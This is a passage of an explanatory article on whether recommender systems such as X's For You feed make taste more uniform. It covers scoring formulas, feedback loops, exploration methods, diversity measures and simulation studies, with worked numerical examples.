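# Homogenisation of taste by recommender systems, and what user control changes

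## What does a recommender score, and what does homogenisation mean?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as videos, songs, posts or products, for each user of a service. Netflix, Pandora, Amazon and the large social networks all use recommender systems. The system computes a predicted score, a number that estimates how a given user will respond to a given item, and shows that user the items with the highest scores. These estimates are based mostly on engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and replies.

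A long-standing worry about recommender systems is that they make the culture people consume more uniform. Homogenisation can mean that each person consumes a smaller range of things, or that different people consume the same things. One can increase while the other decreases. A common proposal for reducing either is user control, meaning any way for a user to deliberately change what the system recommends, such as a "not interested" button, a slider, a written instruction or a choice of feed. Judging the worry or the remedy requires knowing what goes into the score.

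### From candidates to a feed

Running its best model on every item each time someone opens the app would take a large service too much computation, so it works in stages. X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest case to examine because it publishes code for its default "For You" feed. According to the documentation X (2026) released in May, the system first loads the user's recent engagement and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers recent posts by those accounts, along with posts by other accounts that a retrieval model selects. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts. A larger model predicts the user's responses to each remaining post, a formula combines those predictions into one score, and the system sorts the posts by score and keeps the top k. A final filter removes spam and violent material.

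X's recommender shows only a small fraction of the posts it considers. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version of the code and put the pool at about 1,700 candidates per request. For the August 2026 version, the walk-through *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives a few thousand candidates, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 appear in the feed. The other 15 are spares, because the last filter will drop some posts.

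The retrieval step rests on simple arithmetic. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, and a second network does the same for each item. Training adjusts both networks until users' vectors lie close to the vectors of items they engage with. Instagram's Explore page has used the same two-network design, as Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes. To compare a user with an item, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. This is the dot product:

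s_ui = θ_u · β_i

Here θ_u is the vector for user u, β_i is the vector for item i, and s_ui is the score. Suppose the vectors had only two entries, one for comedy and one for politics. A user at (0.8, 0.2) and a sketch show at (0.9, 0.1) have a score of 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A televised debate at (0.3, 0.7) scores 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38 for the same user, so the sketch show ranks first. Real vectors are much longer (256 entries in the small demonstration model that X released in May), and training doesn't give their entries names like "comedy".

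Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) showed in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* that the same formula covers methods that look unrelated. The methods differ in how they fill in the vectors. Content filtering uses tags such as genre, and social filtering uses the user's connections to other people. Matrix factorisation, the classic way of learning from behaviour, works out both sets of vectors from the record of who consumed what. The simplest method ranks by popularity. In that case θ is identical for everybody and β is the number of people who have consumed the item, so every user gets the same list. A popularity recommender therefore pushes users towards the same items by construction, but whether a personalised one also does so is an empirical question.

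### One score from many predictions

A dot product yields one number per user and item, which is enough for finding candidates. For the final ranking, the operators of a social feed want to tell several responses apart, since a reply and a complaint are both engagement. The ranking model therefore predicts a separate probability for each action, and the system adds these up with weights:

S = Σ w_k p_k

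In this formula, p_k is the predicted probability that this user will take action k on this post, and w_k is the weight the platform attaches to that action. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish estimating the probabilities, which is a forecasting task, from setting the weights, which is the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth.

A small example shows how much depends on the judgement. It has two posts and three actions, weighted 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −20 for hiding the post.

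| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(hide) | Score with reply weight 10 | Score with reply weight 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

Post A scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.10, and post B scores 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.23, so B ranks first. If the platform raises the reply weight to 30, A rises to 0.50 and B to 0.33, so A ranks first. The order flips at a reply weight of about 18.7, even though neither the user nor the model's forecasts about them have changed.

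X's real formula has this form. Li and Gao note that the company kept the additive score when it published a new version of its system in January 2026. It released the working weights in August. Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for following the author, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. "Not interested" has a weight of −43.2, muting the author −58.8 and reporting the post −234. In the 2023 code, the weight for a reply was 13.5. With the August weights, and "not interested" in place of "hide", post B from the example gets 0.08 and post A falls to −0.28, because the one-in-a-hundred chance that the user presses "not interested" outweighs the rest of its score.

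The weights in the August code multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not a count of what other people have done. Readers who divided 234, the size of the report weight, by 0.5, the like weight, wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to influence the score. According to an explanation that X's developers added a day later, relayed by Antipov, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, which would make the average report term less than half the size of the average like term.

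Platforms also adjust the weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out when Twitter first opened its code in 2023. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the latest release, puts the like weight at 0.708 and the "not interested" weight at −55.72 as of early December 2026. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so although the "not interested" penalty is numerically larger than in August, it has shrunk relative to a like, from about 86 likes to about 79.

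Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said in an interview reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* that people outside the company can run the ranker themselves. Running it does not establish that X's servers run the same version. In the 2025 version, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the live system depended on a model, service, list or setting that the release left out. The August release added the ranking weights, among other things, so the form of the score is now well established, though any particular number should be quoted with its date.

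X's ranking model scores each post independently of the other candidates, which keeps the scores stable and lets the system store and reuse them. But the weighted sum therefore doesn't account for variety across the feed. If a user's ten best matches are nearly identical posts, the sum puts all ten at the top.

X corrects for this afterwards. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score in the August code, the third keeps about 44%, and later posts keep less, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. One post from a little-known author may be raised to around fifteenth place. This is a form of exploration, which means showing items with low or uncertain scores in order to learn about them. A final step picks a set of posts by weighing their scores against their similarity to one another. These corrections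 all work within one person's feed and do not compare it with anyone else's, so a million people could all receive the same well-varied feed.

### Exposure, choice and taste

Exposure, choice and taste can each become more uniform, and evidence about one is often mistaken for evidence about another. Exposure is what the system shows a user. Choice is what the user then consumes. Taste is what the user would prefer if everything, including things they have not yet come across, were equally easy to find.

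Exposure can change what people choose without changing their taste. Chaney and colleagues simulated users who behave this way. Each user picks the item with the highest score, which is its appeal multiplied by a discount for its place in the list. The discount for the item in place n is n^−0.8, which roughly matches how clicks fall off with rank on real pages. If a user finds item B slightly more appealing than item A, 0.6 against 0.5, but the recommender puts A first and B second, then A scores 0.5, B scores 0.6 × 0.57 = 0.34, and the user picks A. If the recommender swaps the two, the same user picks B. An item in tenth place has to be more than six times as appealing as the item in first place to be chosen over it.

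A log of what people watched or bought reflects both their taste and where the recommender placed each item. If the variety in the log falls, people may have come to like fewer things, which is homogenisation of taste in the strict sense. Or they may like the same things as before but have come across fewer of them, which is homogenisation of choice and might be reversed within a day by a different ranking. Platforms record exposure and choice automatically, but they have to infer taste or ask users about it.

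### Narrowing and convergence

Homogenisation can mean narrowing or convergence. Narrowing means that one user consumes fewer kinds of item, so diversity within that user's consumption falls. Convergence means that different users consume more of the same items, so diversity between users falls. A claim about homogenisation is vague until the reader knows which is meant.

Users can converge on the same items without any individual's diet narrowing. Suppose one user consumes only A, a second only B, a third only C and a fourth only D. A recommender then moves all four to equal parts A and B. Each user now consumes two items instead of one, so a platform could truthfully advertise that it helps each customer discover something new. But all four now have the same diet, and nobody consumes C or D any more.

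Narrowing can also happen without convergence. Suppose four users each consume all four items, and the recommender then steers each user towards a different one, until the first consumes only A, the second only B, and so on. Each user has lost three quarters of their range, and the four, who at first consumed the same items, now have none in common. If they had different preferences to begin with, and each now gets mainly what matches their own, people call this a filter bubble.

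The two can also happen together. If the four start with overlapping pairs (A and B, B and C, C and D, D and A) and all end with A alone, each diet becomes smaller and all the diets become the same.

### How to measure them

Researchers put numbers on these changes with a handful of measures, which answer different questions.

Shannon entropy measures how evenly consumption spreads over items. If p_i is the share of consumption that goes to item i, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i. Someone who consumes a single item has an entropy of 0 bits, an even split between two items gives 1 bit, and an even split over four gives 2 bits. Entropy can be calculated for one person's consumption, to track narrowing, or for everybody's consumption pooled together, to describe the market as a whole. The two values can move in opposite directions.

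The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure how unequally consumption is spread across items. If n items are sorted from least to most consumed and x_i is the consumption of the i-th item, then G = Σ (2i − n − 1) x_i / (n Σ x_i). A value of 0 means all items get equal consumption, and values near 1 mean a few items get nearly all of it. It is the usual measure of whether recommenders favour hits.

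The Jaccard index compares two users directly by dividing the number of items both have consumed by the number at least one has consumed. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets, and a rise in the average over pairs of users is the clearest sign of convergence. In the first case above, any two users start at 0/2 = 0, because they have consumed two items between them and share neither, and end at 2/2 = 1. In the second case they start at 4/4 = 1 and end at 0/2 = 0.

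Researchers have to choose which pairs of users to average over. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user most similar to them, and then with a user chosen at random. The first pairing shows whether like-minded users are becoming more alike, and the second shows whether the whole population is.

Variance can be computed only for items on a numerical scale, such as political slant or musical tempo. The variance within users is the spread of each person's items around that person's average, averaged over all users. The variance between users is the spread of those personal averages. When all users consume the same number of items, the two add up to the total variance. In the examples, A, B, C and D can be placed at 1, 2, 3 and 4.

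| Measure | Specialists moved to A and B: before | After | Generalists moved to one item each: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each user's diet (bits) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Entropy of pooled consumption (bits) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gini coefficient across items | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Jaccard index, any two users | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Variance within users | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Variance between users | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |

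Market-wide figures can miss changes in what individuals consume. In the right-hand half of the table, the four generalists become specialists, so what each person consumes changes completely, yet pooled entropy and the Gini coefficient stay the same. An analyst who had only total sales per item would report no change. In the left-hand half, the same two measures show a loss of diversity. The market as a whole did become less diverse, but no individual's consumption did.

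Each measure misses some differences in what people consume. The Jaccard index ignores quantity, so a person who plays a song once counts the same as one who plays it daily. Variance between users compares only their averages. Someone who consumes A and D and someone who consumes B and C both average 2.5, so the measure treats them as alike even though they have no items in common. All the measures also depend on how finely the researcher categorises the items. A listener who goes from one jazz record to fifty has broadened a lot if the researcher counts records, but not at all if the researcher counts genres.

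### When uniformity is a problem

Narrowing can keep a person from finding things they would have enjoyed, and the omission may persist because what people consume becomes the data for the next model. Convergence mostly harms others. Makers of items with small audiences lose those audiences, and people whose tastes differ from the majority's find less made for them. Chaney and colleagues point out that companies such as Amazon and Netflix use data about what their customers consume to produce content, so recommendations may eventually change what is available as well as what is listed first.

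Neither a narrower range for one person nor more overlap between people is bad in itself. A person who has tried many kinds of podcast and settled on two may have learned something about their own taste. People who love the same music ought to overlap, and a recommender that gave them different music to lower their Jaccard index would serve them worse. Having seen the same film as one's colleagues also has some value. A high score can miss what users value in other ways, and a varied feed of things nobody wanted would be no improvement.

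Uniformity counts against a recommender, then, when it exceeds what people's tastes would produce. Chaney and colleagues measure this by comparing the overlap between users with the overlap the same users would show under an ideal recommender, which would rank every item by its true worth to each user. Any excess is homogenisation that tastes do not explain. They could compute this benchmark because they simulated the users and set their tastes. Nobody has the ideal list for real people, so researchers have to compare groups of users who received different recommendations instead.

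## How does ranking by score create a feedback loop?

Many of the responses a recommender learns from are to items that an earlier version recommended. When the platform trains its next model on these responses, mistakes about what people like can persist and grow, even if nobody's taste changes.

### The loop, step by step

In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) describe the feedback loop as a cycle of three steps. The system recommends items, it collects users' responses, and the platform retrains the model on all the responses so far. The new model's scores determine what users see next.

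Users can respond only to what they see. An item that ranks too low to appear gets no clicks, so the platform has no data on whether anyone would have clicked on it. An item at the top gets some of its clicks because of its position. Unless the platform corrects for both effects, the next model's scores partly reflect exposure rather than appeal. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) notes that even small distortions compound as the cycle repeats.

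Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) describe a longer loop in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, in which what people see also changes what they think, and what they think changes what they engage with. The algorithm sets only the link from engagement to recommendation. As of April 2023, the three researchers thought that each link probably exists, often with small effects, but they knew of no study of real users that had measured the whole loop. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* that limited access to platforms' data still pushes researchers towards simulation. The shorter loop, from showing to clicking to retraining, is simple enough to work through by hand.

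### Two items with the same click rate

Suppose 10% of the people who see video A click on it, and the same is true of video B. The system has to estimate these rates, so it shows each video 20 times. By luck, A gets 3 clicks and B gets 1, which puts the estimates at 15% and 5%. From then on, the system always shows the video with the higher estimate.

The table shows the estimates to expect later, first under that rule and then under a rule that picks one of the two at random in 10% of showings.

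| | Showings of A | Estimate for A | Showings of B | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the trial | 20 | 15% | 20 | 5% |
| 180 showings later, always the higher estimate | 200 | 10.5% | 20 | 5% |
| 1,000 showings later, always the higher estimate | 1,020 | 10.1% | 20 | 5% |
| 1,000 showings later, a tenth at random | 970 | 10.1% | 70 | 8.6% |

Both estimates start five percentage points off, but only A's gets corrected, because the system keeps showing A and has stopped showing B. B would return only if A's estimate fell below 5%, which could happen if, for example, A were shown 41 times in a row without a click. Counting every way this could happen, B has about a 3% chance of ever being shown again.

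Early luck like this is common. Two identical videos tie after 20 showings each only about one time in five. B could fall behind even if it were the better video. With a true click rate of 12%, it would still get at most one click in its first 20 showings about 29% of the time. If it got one click, its chance of returning would still be 3%, because that chance depends only on what happens to A.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this pattern is general. Their theorem covers any procedure in which a better record never makes an option less likely to be chosen, and the past results of an option that isn't chosen don't affect which other option is chosen. An option's average result then tends to understate its true value, because an option with an unlucky start gets fewer trials and its average stays too low, while one with a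 lucky start gets more trials, which bring its average back toward the true value.

In their smallest example, each of two options gets one trial, and a third trial goes to whichever did better, with ties going to option 1. If the true success rates are μ₁ and μ₂, the expected errors are:

error₁ = −½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂

error₂ = −½ μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁)

When both rates are 10%, the expected estimates after three trials are 9.55% and 5.95%, a gap due entirely to the tie-breaking rule. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) shows how large such errors become under a broad class of widely used algorithms, which was largely unknown before.

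Computer scientists call the rule "always choose the highest estimate" greedy. They study it using the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) attributes the rule's failure to partial feedback, and says the rule would work if the system could see how every item would have done each time.

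Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, characterise when a greedy system can get permanently stuck on an inferior option. This requires a "decoy", a false set of estimates that makes the inferior option look best but is accurate about that option. Suppose A's true rate is 10% and B's is 12%, but the system estimates 10% for A and 5% for B. Showing A more often won't reveal the error, because the estimate for A is correct. Where a decoy exists, they prove that the system has some chance, possibly a very small one, of choosing the wrong option forever. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), earlier proofs for unrelated options showed that such failures remain substantially likely even after many starting samples.

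Real services have some protection that the example lacks. Slivkins and colleagues find that the greedy rule can succeed when users are diverse enough and scores follow a simple linear form. An item that loses with one kind of user may then win with another, so the service keeps collecting data on it. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that with enough options the greedy rule does some exploration without being designed to, and in the paper's experiments it beat standard exploring algorithms. Both results concern total reward, which for a recommender would be something like total clicks, and a service can do well on clicks while most of its good items go unseen.

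Deliberate exploration is the direct remedy. The last row of the table shows epsilon-greedy, a method that makes a small share of choices at random. B gets about 50 more showings, and its estimate climbs most of the way back. If B really did have a 5% click rate, the system would lose only about 2.5 clicks out of roughly 100 by showing it those extra times.

Another method ranks items by an upper confidence bound, which is the estimate plus a margin for uncertainty. With a margin of two standard errors, B's total is 5% + 9.7% = 14.7%. A's margin shrinks as its data accumulate, and by about its 210th showing A's total has dropped below B's, so the system shows B again. Slivkins and colleagues say platforms may hesitate to explore at all because the current user risks a worse recommendation while later users get most of the benefit, and because exploration makes the system harder to build.

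The loop can cause convergence or narrowing, depending on whose data go into the estimate. If the platform keeps one estimate per video for everyone, all users converge on A. If it keeps separate estimates for each user, luck may leave one person with A and another with B. Each then sees a narrower range of videos, but the two have not become more alike.

Krauth and colleagues give an example in which both happen. One user likes drama and horror, and another likes drama and science fiction. The system happens to recommend a drama to each, and both rate it highly. It recommends more drama, gets more high ratings, and treats the two as having the same taste. If it had recommended a science-fiction film to both, their ratings would have shown that their tastes differ.

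### Majority tastes and small models

In the two-video example, everyone was equally likely to click. When tastes differ, pooled data can favour the majority's items even without bad luck. Suppose 900 users click on item C 12% of the time and on item D 2%. Another 100 users click on C 2% of the time and on D 30%. Across all users, the click rates are 11% for C and 4.8% for D. Both figures are accurate, but a system that ranks by them puts C first for everyone, including the 100 users who would click on D fifteen times as often as C.

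Pooling also affects personalised models, even though they should separate the two groups. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) examines a common way of learning user and item vectors from behaviour. Training pulls each item's vector towards the vectors of the people who have consumed it. A popular item's vector is pulled towards a point close to the average of all users, because its audience is large and varied, while a niche item's vector depends on a small, specific group. The paper finds that item vectors line up along a direction that tracks popularity, so the scores partly reflect how popular an item already is.

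This is one source of popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to favour already popular items more than users' preferences warrant. The loop strengthens this bias because items with higher scores are shown more often and so gather more data. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) cites simulations in which repeated retraining amplified popularity bias in models such as LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between users and items. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) notes that growing popularity is not a fault in itself, since good items ought to reach more people, but that quality is hard to distinguish from an early advantage.

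The dot product also limits how many different rankings a model with few dimensions (short vectors) can produce. If each vector has one entry, every user gets the items sorted by their single number, in ascending or descending order, so millions of users share two rankings. With two entries, ten items allow at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible orders, and a user whose true order is not among them gets a wrong ranking.

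Real models use vectors with far more entries, but they also rank far more items. In *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) prove a general limit of this kind and find that short vectors widen the gap in rank between popular and little-known items.

Training fits the few available entries to the patterns that explain most of the data, which are mostly the majority's. *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* (2023) describes how this compression discards preference data that the platform has already collected about less popular items. More exploration would not fix this, because the extra data would be compressed in the same way.

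### A simulated community

Chaney and colleagues simulated what the loop does to a whole community. They start from the utility V that user u gets from item i, and split it in two:

V_ui = P_ui + Q_ui

P is the part the user can judge beforehand, for example from a description or past experience, and Q is the part the user does not know in advance. The platform observes neither. P is the appeal that users weigh against an item's place in the list.

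The community has 100 users, whose tastes vary along 20 dimensions, with some tastes much more common than others. At each step, every user consumes one item, and never the same item twice. Ten new items also arrive at each step, and the system mixes them into the recommendations to represent things people find outside the recommender. Chaney and colleagues ran each simulation ten times with different random numbers and averaged the results.

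They compared popularity, content, social and matrix-factorisation recommenders with two benchmarks: a random recommender and the ideal one, which ranks by V.

Each recommender ran on two schedules. In the single-training version, users saw randomly ordered new items for 50 steps, the system trained once, and the simulation continued for 50 more. In the repeated-training version, this start-up period lasted 10 steps and the system retrained at each of the remaining 90. The paper gives the simulation length as 1,000 intervals, but both schedules add up to 100.

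The outcome measure was how much users' overlap exceeded the ideal. After one round of training, users became slightly more alike than was ideal, then drifted back. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than was ideal, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in utility.

That result holds when each user is paired with the most similar other user. With randomly chosen pairs, the popularity recommender produced the most excess overlap. Matrix factorisation and social filtering came next, at about the same level, and content filtering produced the least.

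With every algorithm, simulated users who got less utility relative to the ideal generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbour. This correlation does not establish that the overlap caused the lower utility. Chaney and colleagues suggest that users whose tastes a low-dimensional model captures poorly may suffer most.

The same study also found that matrix factorisation and content filtering led to similar overlap in what users consumed, but matrix factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items.

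The simulation by Chaney and colleagues measures convergence, using the overlap between the items two people consume. They also write that users consume a narrower range of items, but overlap cannot show whether either person's own range has shrunk. Barlacchi and colleagues measured individual diversity and found that it fell over time under every recommender they simulated.

### How much depends on the assumptions

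Preferences are fixed in this simulated world, so users' choices can converge but their tastes cannot.

The paper also assumes that users know, on average, 98% of an item's utility before they choose it, so an item worth 0.50 looks like 0.49. The known share would rarely differ from that average by more than about one percentage point. Users can therefore sort items almost perfectly, and they choose a worse item mainly because a better one is too far down the list.

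People choosing an unfamiliar film or podcast know much less about their options than the simulated users do. A recommender can help them by providing information about items they could not have judged themselves, a benefit the simulation almost entirely leaves out. The simulation shows that ranking can make well-informed people converge, but it is a poor guide to how a real recommender's benefits compare with its drawbacks.

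Another simplification may instead make the effects look smaller. The model assumes that an item's utility doesn't depend on what else the user has consumed, so a tenth similar thriller is worth as much as if it were the first. Chaney and colleagues expect that accounting for the value of variety would make the effects larger.

In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description to test their own software package for such studies. They did not ask for the original code. They used a different version of matrix factorisation and ran 400 trials per recommender and schedule instead of ten. The results were similar in kind but not identical. Repeated training again produced much more excess overlap than single training, and the random recommender again stayed close to the ideal.

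The replication supports the pattern, but it is not fully independent of the original study. The original description left details open, such as whether a new item stays in a user's list after the step in which it appears. Lucherini and colleagues report that these details mattered, and that they ruled out many versions before choosing the one whose results came closest to the original. Some reasonable readings of the model evidently gave results that matched less well.

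When creators could respond to the audience, each shifted their output towards whatever users had just consumed and produced a narrower range over time. This happened under every recommender tested, including the random one, so it did not require recommendations trained on past behaviour. The narrowing was greater under popularity and social filtering.

### Is the loop the cause?

Chaney and colleagues compared a model trained once with one retrained at every step. Retraining repeats the loop, but it also gives the model more recent data and lets it recommend newer items, so this comparison doesn't isolate the loop's effect. Krauth and colleagues isolated it by comparing two matrix-factorisation models that differed only in where their training data came from. Both recommended their top picks, but one learnt from responses to those recommendations and the other from responses to randomly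 chosen items.

One correction that has been tested is CAFL, short for causal adjustment for feedback loops. It builds on reweighting, which divides each response by the probability that the system would show that item to that user. Suppose that in 100 showings, a system collects 90 responses to drama and 10 to science fiction because it shows them 90% and 10% of the time. Each drama response gets a weight of 1/0.9, about 1.11, and each science-fiction response gets a weight of 10. The two genres then count equally, as they would if the system had chosen between them at random. CAFL adds an adjustment for services that never recommend the same item to a user twice.

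Krauth and colleagues ran all three models in two simulated worlds. In the first, fitted to real film ratings from the research site MovieLens, the model that learnt from its own recommendations gave users more similar lists than the model that learnt from random data, and CAFL reduced the similarity. In the second, a re-implementation of Chaney and colleagues' simulation, the model that learnt from random data instead produced the more similar lists of the two, and CAFL raised the similarity.

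In that second world, the loop did not make the lists alike, and breaking it did not help. Krauth and colleagues suggest that a model's built-in tendencies and the amount of data it has can matter more than feedback. They compared what the recommender showed, while Chaney and colleagues compared what users consumed, so the two studies don't contradict each other outright. Still, the finding weakens the claim that the loop causes the convergence, because it comes from a version of the world that first supported that claim.

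CAFL improved accuracy in both worlds, although learning from random data usually worked better. In a separate test with 3,000 simulated users and 1,000 items, CAFL cut the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier correction.

### Correcting for the loop in practice

Reweighting cannot make up for responses that were never collected. In the two-video example, once the system shows only A, the probability of showing B is zero, so there are no new responses to B to reweight. CAFL's adjustment avoids this problem only if each item had some chance of reaching each user at some point. A platform that wants to correct its data therefore has to keep some exploration going.

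Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, tested exploration on one of the largest short-video platforms. In one group, the system reserved some places for new and little-watched videos, and each video stopped qualifying once it had received a set number of positive responses. The researchers split the videos as well as the users between groups. An ordinary experiment splits only the users, so if exploration helped a video find an audience, the system could then recommend it to the comparison group too, and the experiment would miss much of the effect.

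Over three months, about 50% more videos in that group reached a large audience. The figure was similar whether "large" meant ten thousand further positive responses or ten million.

In another live test, which lasted six weeks, the platform replaced each video's score with a random draw from the range of plausible scores, which is wider when there is less data. The number of topics a user responded positively to rose by 1.25%. Exploration helped videos find audiences far more than it widened the range of topics a user responded to. The experiments did not measure whether users became less alike. Su and colleagues note that recommending uncertain items often lowers engagement in the short term.

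Most research on corrections has not tested whether they keep working as the model retrains, which is what matters for a feedback loop. Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 records up to August 2025 and found only 24 studies that tested a correction over repeated rounds or on live users. Most of the 24 changed how the model trains, such as by reweighting the data or altering what the model optimises. The review also cites simulations in which a correction worked at first but failed in the long run.

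Ten of the 24 studies included a live test, and seven of those reported only performance measures, such as click-through rates. Such measures do not capture whether people's feeds became more varied or less alike, so the effect of most of these corrections on homogenisation in a live service remains unknown.

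## Do simulated users grow alike, or only narrower?

Some studies find that recommender systems put people in filter bubbles, and others find that these systems move everyone towards the same popular items. Simulations have produced both results. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers define the two outcomes and what they compare the recommender with.

### Two outcomes, several definitions

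In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) wrote that they knew of only two earlier studies that had examined filter bubbles and homogeneity together. Nguyen and colleagues (2014) used film ratings from MovieLens, and Aridor and colleagues (2020) used a simulation. Both studies treated a filter bubble as a narrow range in what one person consumes, and homogeneity as overlap in what different people consume. They found that personalised recommendations reduced filter bubbles but increased homogeneity, which looked like a direct trade-off.

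But "filter bubble" can also mean that people with different preferences have little in common, and then more overlap weakens the bubble by definition. Anwar and colleagues therefore build both definitions from the variance between users and the variance within users:

filter bubble effect = between / within

homogeneity = 1 / √(between² + within²)

The formulas can be tried on the four users from the first section, with items A to D placed at 1 to 4.

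| | Variance between users | Variance within users | Filter bubble effect | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each user consumes a different single item | 1.25 | 0 | unbounded | 0.8 |
| All four consume A and B | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 4 |
| All four consume everything | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.8 |

The first definition behaves as it should. The second gives four specialists and four generalists the same score, because it roughly measures how widely everyone's pooled consumption is spread. A rise in that score could come from narrowing, convergence or both, so the two variances are more informative when reported separately.

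### What happens to unusual tastes

In the simulation by Anwar and colleagues, each item has a quality q and a genre g, and each user has a favourite genre p, all of them plain numbers. The utility that user j gets from item i is its quality minus its distance from the user's favourite genre:

U(j, i) = q_i − |p_j − g_i|

Favourite genres cluster around 0, so a user at 20 has unusual taste. That user would get 100 − 2 = 98 from an item of quality 100 at genre 18, and 115 − 20 = 95 from a hit of quality 115 at genre 0.

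Users don't know these numbers. They have a rough impression of each item's quality and genre, plus the information the recommender provides, and they combine these signals using weights learnt in ten practice worlds. The simulation runs for 100 rounds with 1,000 users. In each round, five new items arrive and every user consumes one item they have not had before.

Anwar and colleagues ran seven recommenders 15 times each. Four are benchmarks that show users nothing, the true genre, the true quality, or both. The other three rely on past consumption. One shows how often people have consumed each item, another gives more weight to consumption by similar users, and the third shows both figures.

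Compared with no recommendations, all three consumption-based recommenders made users more alike, greatly reducing the variance between them. Users did not become narrower on average, since the average variance within users hardly changed.

The cause is the loop that strengthens popularity bias. Here, that bias favours items near genre 0, where most users' tastes lie. A user at genre 20 can see that a hit has a huge audience, but can't tell how much of that audience reflects quality and how much reflects other people's tastes. Users with unusual tastes therefore moved furthest from their own preferences, towards the most common genres.

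The average range of genres each user consumed stayed steady, but users with common tastes consumed a narrower range than they did without recommendations, while users with unusual tastes consumed a wider one.

When users had perfect information about quality and genre, they stayed close to their favourite genres and differed more from one another. The filter bubble effect was stronger than with no recommendations. In this model, well-informed people choose a strong filter bubble, and the other recommenders make users more alike than their tastes alone would.

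Chaney and colleagues also found convergence, but their users knew almost everything about the items and were steered by position in a list. In this simulation, users know much less, and no list limits their choice. Convergence is a more credible result because two different mechanisms lead to it. It also held when Anwar and colleagues split tastes into two clusters instead of one.

The finding about individual breadth is less secure. By the last round, the simulated world contains 510 items and each user has consumed 100 of them without repeats. Users soon run out of the items that suit them best and have to choose others further from their tastes. On a real service with millions of items, where people can replay a favourite song indefinitely, their consumption could narrow much more.

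Anwar and colleagues also tried two alternative recommenders. Binned consumption compares each item's count with others in its own genre:

(item's count − genre average) / genre standard deviation

A jazz record with 300 listeners scores 4 if jazz records average 100 listeners with a standard deviation of 50. A pop song with 1,000 listeners scores only 0.5 if pop songs average 900 with a standard deviation of 200. With recommendations based on these scores, simulated users consumed the favourites of many genres. Each user's range widened a lot, but the differences between users shrank because everyone received the same recommendations. Utility was about the same as under ordinary consumption-based recommenders.

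The other alternative, skewed top pick, multiplies the user's own impression of an item's quality by the distance of its genre from 0, and recommends the top-scoring quarter of items. Users with common tastes tried unusual items on both sides of the centre, while users with unusual tastes stayed near their favourites. Both variances rose, but users did no better than with no recommendations, because they lost the information about quality from other people's choices.

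### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

Several studies report that recommendations make each person's consumption more varied but consumption as a whole less varied. Researchers call this the diversity paradox, although the example of the four specialists who all end up with A and B shows that the two effects don't contradict each other. In February 2026, Barlacchi and colleagues set out to test whether the pattern lasts over time.

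The simulated users are based on records of 1,021 Amazon customers choosing among 1,448 items and 366 Last.fm listeners choosing among 9,254 artists. The simulation covers two years, day by day, and each user takes as many items on a given day as the real person did. An adoption rate between 0 and 1 sets the chance that a user picks from the recommender's top 20 rather than choosing unaided. The researchers tested eight recommenders at five adoption rates and retrained each one monthly on what the simulated users had consumed.

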